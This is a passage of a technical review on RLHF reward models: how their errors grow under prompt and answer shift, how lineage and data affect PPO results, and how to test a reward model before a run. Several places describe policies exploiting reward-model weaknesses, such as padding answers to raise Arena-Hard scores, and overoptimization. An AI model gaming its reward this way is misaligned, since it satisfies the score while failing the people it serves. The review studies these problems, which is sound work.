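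If other models wrote the labeled answers, C_pol compares the policy with those models, not the starting policy. C_pol can then be large before training begins, and the KL divergence from the starting policy will not show this.

### What the bound leaves out

How close a reward model's error comes to the bound depends on where its errors lie. If the labeled data is 1% code, and the reward model is exactly right on chat but scores every code answer 0.5 too high, its root-mean-square error on that data is only 0.05. In a run that is half code, its average error is 0.25, almost the most that a C_prompt of 5.03 allows. A reward model that scored every answer 0.05 too high would have the same root-mean-square error on the labeled data, but its average error in the run would stay at 0.05.

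Neither of these errors would do harm, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change which answers training favors. A team can't detect such an offset from preference labels. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't observe the root-mean-square error from pairwise labels, so they can't simply calculate the bound for their own reward models.

The bound treats all errors alike, but the harmful ones are those that favor bad answers over good ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models score the answers of certain language models too highly relative to human votes. A correction based on only two models also improved agreement with human preferences on other models, so the bias probably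 comes from features that many models share.

The direction of the error can also depend on the policy. Process reward models score each step of a solution by estimating the chance that it will lead to a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that these models consistently overestimate this chance. Their estimates do not depend on which model will finish the solution, so the overestimate is largest for weaker models.

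Some reward models stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps, using a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout. This gap is the quantity that the bound limits. However, 100 steps on questions with known answers is a fairly easy test.

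If the labeled data omits a domain, such as code, that domain's ratio divides by zero and the bound is infinite, although a pretrained reward model would presumably still do better than chance there. Language models give every answer some probability, so the answer ratio stays finite, but it can be enormous. Suppose the starting policy gives a particular answer with a probability of one in a trillion, and the trained policy gives it 1% of the time. This change adds only about 0.2 nats of KL divergence but raises C_pol to at least 10,000, even though an answer that appears 1% of the time can't change the average error by more than 0.01.

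The bound also assumes that an answer deserves the same reward in the run as in the labeled data. If users in the run have different preferences from the annotators, a reward model can match every label and still give answers the wrong reward for those users.

### Measured losses in accuracy

Direct measurements give a better idea of typical losses. Most report accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured prompt shift and answer shift separately. They used a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, to judge summaries. They then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German:

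| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

(The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) attributes the 65.7% to random word changes, but it comes from translation.)

Calibration error is the average gap between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy. Of 100 choices made with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. Translating the answers made the reward model less accurate and more overconfident, while translating the prompts lowered its accuracy by only two points. Translating the prompts may have had less effect on accuracy partly because the two answers being compared share a prompt, so the prompt's effects on their scores partly cancel.

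LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Light edits to the answers lowered accuracy faster than confidence. Heavy edits lowered confidence as well, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. Random edits only crudely imitate how training changes a policy's answers. But if the pattern carries over, a reward model is most likely to be confidently wrong about answers that differ only slightly from its training data, the kind a policy produces early in a run.

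Even random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. This suggests that the reward model scored the summaries largely without regard to the text they were supposed to summarize. This makes the model appear robust to changes in the prompt, but it is a weakness when the prompt determines which answer is better.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests for this weakness with sets of four answers in different styles, each with a prompt that suits it. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project averaged 70.0%, compared with 64.7% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. The newer project's very large dataset evidently did not solve the problem.

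Switching languages changes both the prompts and the answers. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated an English benchmark into 23 languages. Conventional reward models lost more than 8% in accuracy on average and over 13% at worst, while language models prompted to act as judges lost an average of 3%. One conventional model, URM-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Its accuracy fell by 20.8 points on chat but only 6.6 on reasoning, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Poor translations explain part of the loss, since reward models did better on better translations. *mR3* (2025) reports that reward models still do worse outside English, though it bases this on *M-RewardBench* and one later study.

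Switching to a different English dataset can cost even more. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on five others. Average accuracy was 3 to 14 points lower than on the original dataset. Some test sets are simply harder or noisier than others, so comparing several reward models on the same test is fairer. These are the results for a 2-billion-parameter model:

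| Training data | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena votes | 54.2% | 74.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 74.4% |

HH-RLHF contains human judgments of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgments on prompts from many sources. On HH-RLHF, reward models trained on other datasets were 12 to 16 points worse than the in-domain model. On Arena votes, however, the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the in-domain model. UltraFeedback is several times larger than the Arena dataset and covers a wide range of prompts, which seems to have made up for the mismatch.

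Few studies measure how answer shift affects a trained policy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained one reward model on pairs of answers from the policy itself, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same prompts and GPT-4.1 labels for both. After GRPO with the first reward model, the policy had a win rate of 26.8% and scored 0.304 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. With the second, its win rate was 22.4% and its HealthBench score was 0.280. Training on better answers thus produced a worse reward model for this policy, probably because the policy rarely wrote anything like them. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged. The researchers suspect that Gemini's answers mainly taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to an AI judge.

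### What more data from the same source can fix

More comparisons from the same source can lower the reward model's error on that kind of data, but they leave C unchanged. Tang and colleagues note that comparisons closer to the policy's prompts and answers also lower C, but they give no rule for dividing a budget between the two kinds of comparisons.

A rough calculation shows how much it can matter which comparisons a team adds. It assumes that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, as in simple statistical models. Suppose a team has 100,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 are code, and plans a run that is half code. Collecting another 900,000 in the same proportions would divide the error, and so the bound, by 3.2. Adding 10,000 code comparisons instead would raise the share of code to 10% and cut C_prompt from 5.0 to 1.67. Together with the slightly larger total,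 this would also divide the bound by 3.2. Given the results on data scale, large reward models probably improve more slowly than the square root, which would further favor adding code comparisons.

Answer shift is harder to fix with more of the same data, because the starting policy seldom writes the answers that matter later. Suppose one answer in a million contains a trick that the reward model overrates and that training will make common. Each comparison has two answers, so collecting 100 examples of the trick would take about 50 million comparisons. Giving more weight to the most relevant existing comparisons, a possible remedy once a run is failing, can't add missing examples. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that this kind of reweighting requires existing data that covers the new material and labels that would stay the same in the new setting.

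Some errors may persist even with unlimited comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with a toy problem in which the policy picks points on a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model was accurate for the starting policy's choices, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Real reward models have billions of parameters and should be able to fit a much wider range of answers, so their accuracy may drop less.

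## Choosing an off-the-shelf reward model or training one for the task

A team that needs a reward model can download an off-the-shelf one or train its own. The off-the-shelf model has often learned from far more comparisons, but the team's own dataset is usually closer to the planned run. The choice often depends on whether too few comparisons or mismatched ones would do more harm.

Evidence is mixed on how much the choice of reward model matters. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models with quite different benchmark accuracy worked about equally well in PPO. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found the same for one group of reward models but got a very different result for the rest.

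### One policy and seventeen reward models

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for reward models. In most of its tasks, the model must give the one good answer out of four the highest score, so guessing earns about 25%. To test whether a high score predicts a good training run, Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 different reward models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks before PPO. The runs used prompts from Tulu 3's preference dataset and a KL coefficient of 0.05.

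The reward models differed in their training data and in their lineage, the chain of base model and training stages from which a model descends. Nine of them matched the run in both respects, since they descended from Tulu 3 8B and had learned from Tulu comparisons:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, Tulu comparisons included | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
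| Tulu lineage, only Skywork comparisons | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

(The best-of-16 column averages a different set of benchmarks, so its numbers are comparable only with each other.)

Within the matched group, the reward model's benchmark accuracy made almost no difference to the policy's score. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 60.2, and one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. Tulu 3 8B DPO, trained on the same preference data with direct preference optimization, scores 60.3.

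The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, but the policy gained little from training with them. The one that scored 72.9 was also the best at picking one of 16 answers, yet after PPO with it the policy averaged 54.5, only 0.4 points above its starting level. Another of the three can be compared fairly cleanly with two of the matched models, because it was trained on the Tulu comparisons alone, with the same learning rate and number of epochs as those two. The policy reached 56.4 with this model, and 59.5 and 60.3 with the two matched models. The 0.8-point difference between the matched models gives a rough idea of the noise.

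Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training.

A mismatch in the reward model's training data lowered the policy's score less than a mismatch in its lineage. The two reward models with matching lineage that were trained only on an older Skywork collection of 80,000 comparisons brought the policy to 57.0 and 58.5. When Malik and colleagues added the Tulu comparisons and kept the better model's settings, the score rose to 60.4. They attribute the difference to the prompts, but the Tulu dataset is also more than three times as large as the Skywork one and includes answers written by the starting policy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effects of the answers and data scale.

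None of the five mismatched reward models left the policy worse than it began. The only run that ended far below the starting level, at 38.0, used a reward model trained on deliberately flipped labels. That model picked the good answer only 6.1% of the time, well below chance, so it rewarded the policy for bad answers. In this experiment, mismatch removed most of the gains expected from training but did not cause collapse.

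The reported results may hide some failures, though. The researchers gave the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would appear at its peak. A policy that declined slowly from the first step would appear at about 54, roughly where the worst Llama-based result lies.

The experiment also covers only one policy, with one or two runs per setting. The software is more complicated when the policy and reward model have different tokenizers, so the researchers used only reward models that share Tulu's. That excluded reward models based on Qwen or Gemma, and all the evidence on foreign lineage comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

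### Unfamiliar prompts at NVIDIA

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe much worse consequences. They trained reasoning models in a series of reinforcement learning stages, beginning with RLHF. They found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made this first stage unstable and sometimes made it collapse, which they attributed to inaccurate or misleading scores. They therefore took the policy's prompts from the reward model's own preference dataset and removed those about mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check answers more reliably. In an early experiment that kept the mathematics prompts, the policy's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell by 2%.

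This account comes from practical experience rather than a controlled comparison like the RewardBench 2 experiment, but the two are reasonably consistent. NVIDIA's final recipe had no KL penalty and ran for about 800 steps, so little constrained the policy when the scores were wrong. A mismatch that only causes a tightly constrained run to fail to improve the policy could plausibly make a less constrained run collapse.

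The reward model learned from 82,000 comparisons, a modest number by current standards. About 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human judgments. The team also generated comparisons in which the worse answer came from the stronger of two models. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote a prompt to be slightly off topic, a newer version answered the rewritten prompt, and the older version answered the original. A reward model can't get such a comparison right just by preferring the stronger model's style.

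The team trained the reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and used it on policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters. One of the 8B policies is "unified", meaning that it can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. Arena-Hard uses an AI judge to rate answers to difficult user requests, while IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a word limit:

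| Policy | Arena-Hard before | Arena-Hard after | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B unified | 70.0 | 90.1 | 70.8 | 50.1 |
| 8B reasoning | 71.7 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 45.5 |
| 14B reasoning | 76.9 | 93.1 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

(The changes that the paper prints for the 14B model do not match its own before and after scores.)

Most other benchmark scores improved too, including those for programming, although the stage contained no programming prompts. The fall on IFEval was large, and matching the prompts did not prevent it. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model encouraged qualities people prefer in an answer, which can conflict with strict constraints. Matching the prompts is therefore no protection if the labels carry little information about what the team wants. The next training stage, which used a program to check the constraints, brought IFEval scores back up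 to between 81 and 90.

The size of the reward model also affected the outcome. The team trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its Arena-Hard score mainly by writing longer answers. The largest kept answer length much steadier and led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025. Early runs with the 7B reward model stayed stable for only about 350 steps until the team added further stabilizing measures. The 72B reward model needed none of these measures, though that test used a different policy. A forecast based only on the number of comparisons and their domain mismatch with the run would not have predicted this difference.

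*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, shows the same problem with an off-the-shelf reward model used unchanged, in this case an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project. On prompts from HelpSteer3, which had worked well for NVIDIA, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex instructions were also unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met all the constraints. The team settled on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, which is less varied.

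This was partly predictable from the benchmark results. On RewardBench 2, that reward model scores 94.0 on safety and 96.4 on staying on topic, but only 50.0 on precise instructions. A team that can't change its reward model can at least leave out the types of prompts it scores inaccurately.

### How much lineage matters

NVIDIA's policies descend from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, which the team had fine-tuned partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The reward model descends from Qwen2.5, an earlier generation. The policies and reward model are less closely related in ancestry than Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which share a base model, but the policies gained 16 to 20 points on Arena-Hard.

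This shows that a reward model can be useful without sharing the policy's lineage, but not whether a matched one would have worked better, because NVIDIA had none to compare it with in training. The team built reward models on Qwen3-14B, but these scored lower on the original RewardBench than the equivalent from Qwen2.5 (91.7 against 93.2, at best). The reward model was also about nine times the size of the 8B policies, whereas in the RewardBench 2 experiment the reward model and policy were the same size.

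Two generations of models from one developer may also be more alike than their names suggest. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) estimated what kinds of text several model families were pretrained on. Among the families whose estimates differed, Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 were the closest to each other. The study did not include Qwen3.

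A larger reward model probably isn't enough on its own. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 policy with PPO against several reward models, including the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, which descends from Qwen2.5 and was trained on forum data and then on UltraFeedback. The paper's own 7-billion-parameter reward model, POLAR-7B, improved the policy by an average of 9.0% over 20 benchmarks and left it 6.7% ahead of the policy trained with WorldPM. WorldPM's gain must therefore have been only about 2%, similar to the small gains in the RewardBench 2 experiment from reward models whose lineage differed from the policy's. However, POLAR-7B has an advantage over ordinary reward models because it sees a reference answer to each prompt.

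Nobody has established why lineage matters when it does. In the best-of-16 results, the Llama-based reward model judged the starting policy's answers better than any of the matched models did, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it can't judge Tulu's writing. The problem must come either from answers the policy starts to write later or from the way PPO turns scores into updates.

The second possibility is worth checking because it would be easy to fix. If one reward model spreads its scores half as widely as another, the policy moves less, just as if the KL coefficient had been doubled. Malik and colleagues reran the Llama-based reward models with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap to the matched models remained. But that reduction would only compensate for scores about a third narrower. NVIDIA used GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard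 deviation, so differences in spread cancel out. That could be one reason foreign lineage did so little harm there.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) takes precautions against all of these problems. It builds each reward model on the same model as the policy and reuses the reward model's training prompts. It also measures the mean and spread of each reward model's scores on the starting policy's answers, and uses them to rescale the rewards.

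Reward models slightly favor text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that each group of reward models sharing a base model ranked that model's answers higher than the other groups did. The preference persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. It could pull a policy built on a different base model toward the style of the reward model's base, though the effect is small and may have little to do with the lost gains.

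### What a reward model inherits

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show how the base model can influence a reward model's scores even when the comparisons are identical. They gave reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of such questions, those based on Llama favored words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The Llama and Gemma base models differ in the same way, even before instruction training.

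The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stayed the same. Training on more data reduced the gap, and with about 100,000 comparisons it became small. The gap between Qwen and either of them did not close with that amount. Other researchers had trained another pair of reward models with a method that preserves more of the base model, and a large gap remained between those two after more than 630,000 comparisons.

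This fits the simplified case above, where a weight that the comparisons never test keeps its initial value. Pretraining sets that value, and few preference datasets contain much about love or freedom. The experiment probably overstates how long such biases last, because its method updated only a small set of added weights. One-word answers are also very different from the text that a policy writes. But a team can't assume that two reward models trained on the same preference data will reward the same things.

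Other evidence suggests that, once there is enough shared training data, it does more than shared lineage to make reward models score answers alike. *PoEM* (2026) tried to reproduce the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model from Skywork-Reward-V2 by combining the scores of other reward models. Five smaller models from the same project, trained on the same comparisons but based on either Qwen3 or Llama 3.2, explained 87% of the variation in its scores between answers to the same prompt, compared with 55% for nine reward models from other groups. Part of this difference arises because the smaller Skywork models were also more accurate than the others.

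The same study trained policies against the smaller reward models and then scored them with the large one. Policies trained against either the Qwen3-4B or the Llama-3.2-3B version scored about as high as a policy trained against the large model directly. So a reward model can substitute for one from a different family if both learned from the same very large dataset, in this case Skywork's 26 million comparisons. The Llama-based models that did badly in the RewardBench 2 experiment had learned from at most 350,000, which may not be enough to override what they inherited from their base models.

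The choice of base model also affects ordinary accuracy. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same small dataset. The best alternatives to Llama 3, the usual choice at the time, scored up to 14% higher on RewardBench at a similar size, and most came from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. A reward model built directly on the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 72.9, while one built on the same model after Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning scored 84.2. Tulu 3's later training stages lowered the score to 80.2.

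Malik and colleagues did not see that later decline. With a much larger preference dataset, reward models built on the three stages of Tulu 3 scored between 68.2 and 68.7 on the harder benchmark. Perhaps the stage matters less with more preference data, although the two studies also used different benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher as a base model, at 72.8, but worked worst in PPO. A team that picks the most accurate base model can therefore miss the one that suits its policy. The 40-model search took about 4,500 GPU hours and included no policy training.

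### In-domain reward models can fail too

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares the two options directly in creative writing. Its reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. Some were off-the-shelf Qwen3 models, and others were trained on roughly 20,000 pairs of human-written stories, with labels from a 32-billion-parameter model that also served as the gold evaluator. At each step of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the reward model picked one, and the policy learned from that comparison.

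When the judges had 4 billion parameters and gave only a verdict, the policy trained with the in-domain judge peaked at a gold rating of 961, compared with 476 for the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the first policy would win about 94% of direct comparisons with the second.

Part of this advantage came from training the in-domain judges on the gold evaluator's own labels. A team that trains on its own annotators' judgments is in a similar position, so the comparison is still fair for practical purposes. It shows the value of the right labels as much as that of the right kind of text.

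The result was different with judges that wrote out their reasoning first. The policy trained with the in-domain judge rose to 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542 at that step. The in-domain judge was much more accurate on human-written stories, at about 83% against 60% for the off-the-shelf judge. Its training data matched the prompts of the run, but people had written all the stories in it, so its training included nothing like the policy's own writing. Raychev and colleagues leave the cause open, though answer shift would explain it.

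Even the successful policy lost much of its variety. When its gold rating peaked, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A larger judge helped here, as a larger reward model had at NVIDIA. Among the verdict-only judges, a 14-billion-parameter model worked best with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

### What each choice costs

Using an off-the-shelf reward model requires no labels or training. It makes most sense for best-of-N, where a reward model from a different lineage than the policy did no harm, or for a run whose prompts resemble those the reward model was trained on. A bad choice wastes the RL run. Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU hours. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took them 64 GPU hours per epoch, a twelfth as much, so skipping this step saves relatively little compute. A trial run of a tenth of the full length would use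 slightly more GPU time than one epoch of reward model training.

A team with a few thousand comparisons can fine-tune a finished reward model on them. At the rate above, 10,000 comparisons would take about two GPU hours, so almost all the cost is in the labels. Fine-tuning keeps the downloaded model's lineage but brings its training data closer to the run. The evidence that this helps is indirect. In the experiments with forum votes described earlier, the extra training helped most when the later dataset was small. When NVIDIA started its 72-billion-parameter reward model from the forum-trained one, it was ahead early in training. By the end of training on the 82,000 comparisons, the model started from plain Qwen2.5 had overtaken it on RewardBench, 95.2 to 94.1. Starting from a finished reward model is probably worthwhile with 5,000 comparisons but not with 80,000.

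Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model. The team uses the published comparisons and settings to train a new reward model from its own fine-tuned policy, so the two models share a lineage. This takes 64 GPU hours per epoch and needs no new labels, but it only works if the developers have released their data. It also doesn't reduce the mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the run's prompts, which is why the two Skywork-only reward models fell short. Adding comparisons from the planned domain would address that mismatch, as would taking the run's prompts from the reward model's dataset, as NVIDIA did. For a general-purpose assistant, this looks like the best trade-off of the four options.

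Collecting new comparisons and training from scratch is worth the expense when no public dataset covers the domain, or when the team's standards differ from those of public annotators. Collecting new comparisons is also the only way to get comparisons between the policy's own answers. Labels from a larger model are cheaper than human ones, but a reward model trained on them learns the larger model's preferences.

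A large reward model adds to the computation required. Malik and colleagues used 1,280 GPU hours on each of their 70-billion-parameter reward models, and a model of that size needs roughly nine times as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter one for every answer it scores during the run. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's successor project uses an even larger reward model, with 235 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning and compares every pair of answers to a prompt. Eight answers would require 28 comparisons. The project's training prompts again include those from HelpSteer3, the dataset family behind the reward model.

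## Testing a reward model before the run

A team that has chosen a reward model can test it before using hundreds of GPU hours on reinforcement learning. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, starting with looking up a published score and ending with training small models and extrapolating. Several use answers sampled from the starting policy, and the same sample can be used for all of those tests.

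### Benchmark accuracy

Developers often publish a reward model's accuracy on public benchmarks, so a team can look it up without running any tests. Two studies from 2024 tested how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model then served as the gold reward, with each of the other nine as its proxy, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the gold reward gained by a policy trained against the proxy with that gained by one trained against the gold model. They call the shortfall policy regret. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and 0 when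 they are unrelated.) Some reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies.

This setup probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor than it is. Flipping labels at random mostly adds noise, so the ten models differed more in the number of mistakes they made than in the kind. Reward models from different developers also differ in their data and base models.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine popular reward models to label training data for the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes on the results. Among these strong reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a worse policy. Accuracy on a separate set of human votes predicted policy quality much better, with a correlation of 0.77. For accuracy in the prompt categories where a reward model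 did worst, the correlation was 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.96, so the difference from 0.77 could easily be chance. The policies also learned by direct preference optimization from labels collected once, which probably allows less overoptimization than PPO does.

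More recent results are less encouraging. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies against 13 reward models. No accuracy measure they tried had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gain in gold reward, and some correlations were negative. They measured accuracy on the training prompts, so prompt mismatch can't explain the weak correlations. Malik and colleagues likewise saw almost no relation between accuracy and policy performance among the reward models that matched their policy. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that how easily a policy could exploit a reward model mattered more than the reward model's RewardBench score.

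Benchmarks tend to predict a run's results better when they come from the same domain. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60% of the variation in results across 17 GRPO runs, while *M-RewardBench*, the multilingual benchmark described earlier, explained less than 10%. In *ToolRM* (2025), scores on a benchmark for calling software tools had an average correlation of 0.84 with best-of-32 results on such tasks. But a benchmark from the same domain can still predict poorly. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks of personal preferences had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with PPO results. Each of these papers introduced the benchmark that did best in its comparison, so independent tests might show smaller advantages.

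For reward models that write out their reasoning, it helps to check the reasoning as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) evaluated several such models on HelpSteer3. Their accuracy was between 73% and 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies. A stricter score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality.

A very low benchmark score is still a good reason to reject a reward model, but small differences in accuracy are a poor basis for choosing among models that all score well.

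### Accuracy on the starting policy's answers

Most benchmark answers come from models other than the one a team plans to train. For a test closer to the planned run, the team can sample pairs of answers to its own prompts from its starting policy and ask annotators to mark the better answer in each pair. It can then measure the reward model's accuracy on these pairs.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a reward model gets 70% of 200 pairs right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 64% to 76%, which is narrow enough to identify a bad reward model but too wide to tell which of two decent ones is better.

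Splitting the pairs by domain makes the results much less certain. With 40 pairs in each of five domains, each interval is about 14 points either way. Even if the true accuracy were 70% in all five, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 62%. A team that wants to act on its weakest domain needs a couple of hundred pairs in each. A team comparing two reward models should test both on the same pairs. If the models disagree on 40 of 200 pairs, the difference between their accuracies is uncertain by about 6 points, compared with 9 if each were tested on a separate set.

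Studies disagree on whether fresh answers are worth collecting. Wen and colleagues built test sets that each used a single model's answers. Using answers from the model they planned to train slightly raised the rank correlation with PPO results, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered the correlation with best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found a clearer benefit. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons. Some comparisons used the starting policy's answers, and the rest used UltraFeedback's, which came from other models:

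| Comparisons from the starting policy | Accuracy on its answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback's answers but badly on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. A team that tested only on UltraFeedback would have picked the reward model trained without any of the policy's answers.

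The two results probably differ because the researchers made their reward models differently. Random label noise, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, hurts accuracy on every kind of answer, so it shows up on any test set. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the answers, a form of domain mismatch that shows up only in tests on the policy's own answers. A team comparing off-the-shelf reward models usually faces this second problem.

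Which answers the annotators compare also matters. Wen and colleagues found that pairs of a very good answer and a middling one predicted PPO results best, while best-of-N results depended more on telling middling answers from poor ones. PPO moves the policy further toward good answers, so the reward model has to rank those correctly. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

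Some ranking mistakes do little harm, because reinforcement learning generally makes an answer more likely only if it scores above the average of the policy's current answers. If a reward model scores a bad answer above a good one, but both below that average, the bad answer usually won't become more likely. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a mistake when every worse answer scores below the average. It usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy, although its correlation with the outcome also stayed below 0.4.

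A reward model's mistake can even help training. In one simulation, the best answer earned a reward of 1, a decent answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the policy started out much more likely to write the decent answer, it settled on that answer and took a long time to find the best one. When the decent answer was wrongly scored at −1, the policy went straight to the best answer. Ordinary accuracy does not distinguish this helpful error from any other.

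### The spread of scores

A reward model can rank answers correctly and still be a slow teacher if it gives them nearly equal scores. In a simplified policy that has one adjustable number for each answer, its logit, training without a KL penalty changes that number at the rate

(probability of the answer) × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the policy writes two answers equally often, and two reward models both rank them correctly. One scores them 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is 0.5 and the better answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The other scores them 0.51 and 0.49, so the logit rises at 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is 40 times slower.

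Razin and colleagues prove that a run slowed by low reward variance can't speed up quickly, because low variance also limits how fast the gradient can grow. The time needed to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for both the gold reward and the proxy.

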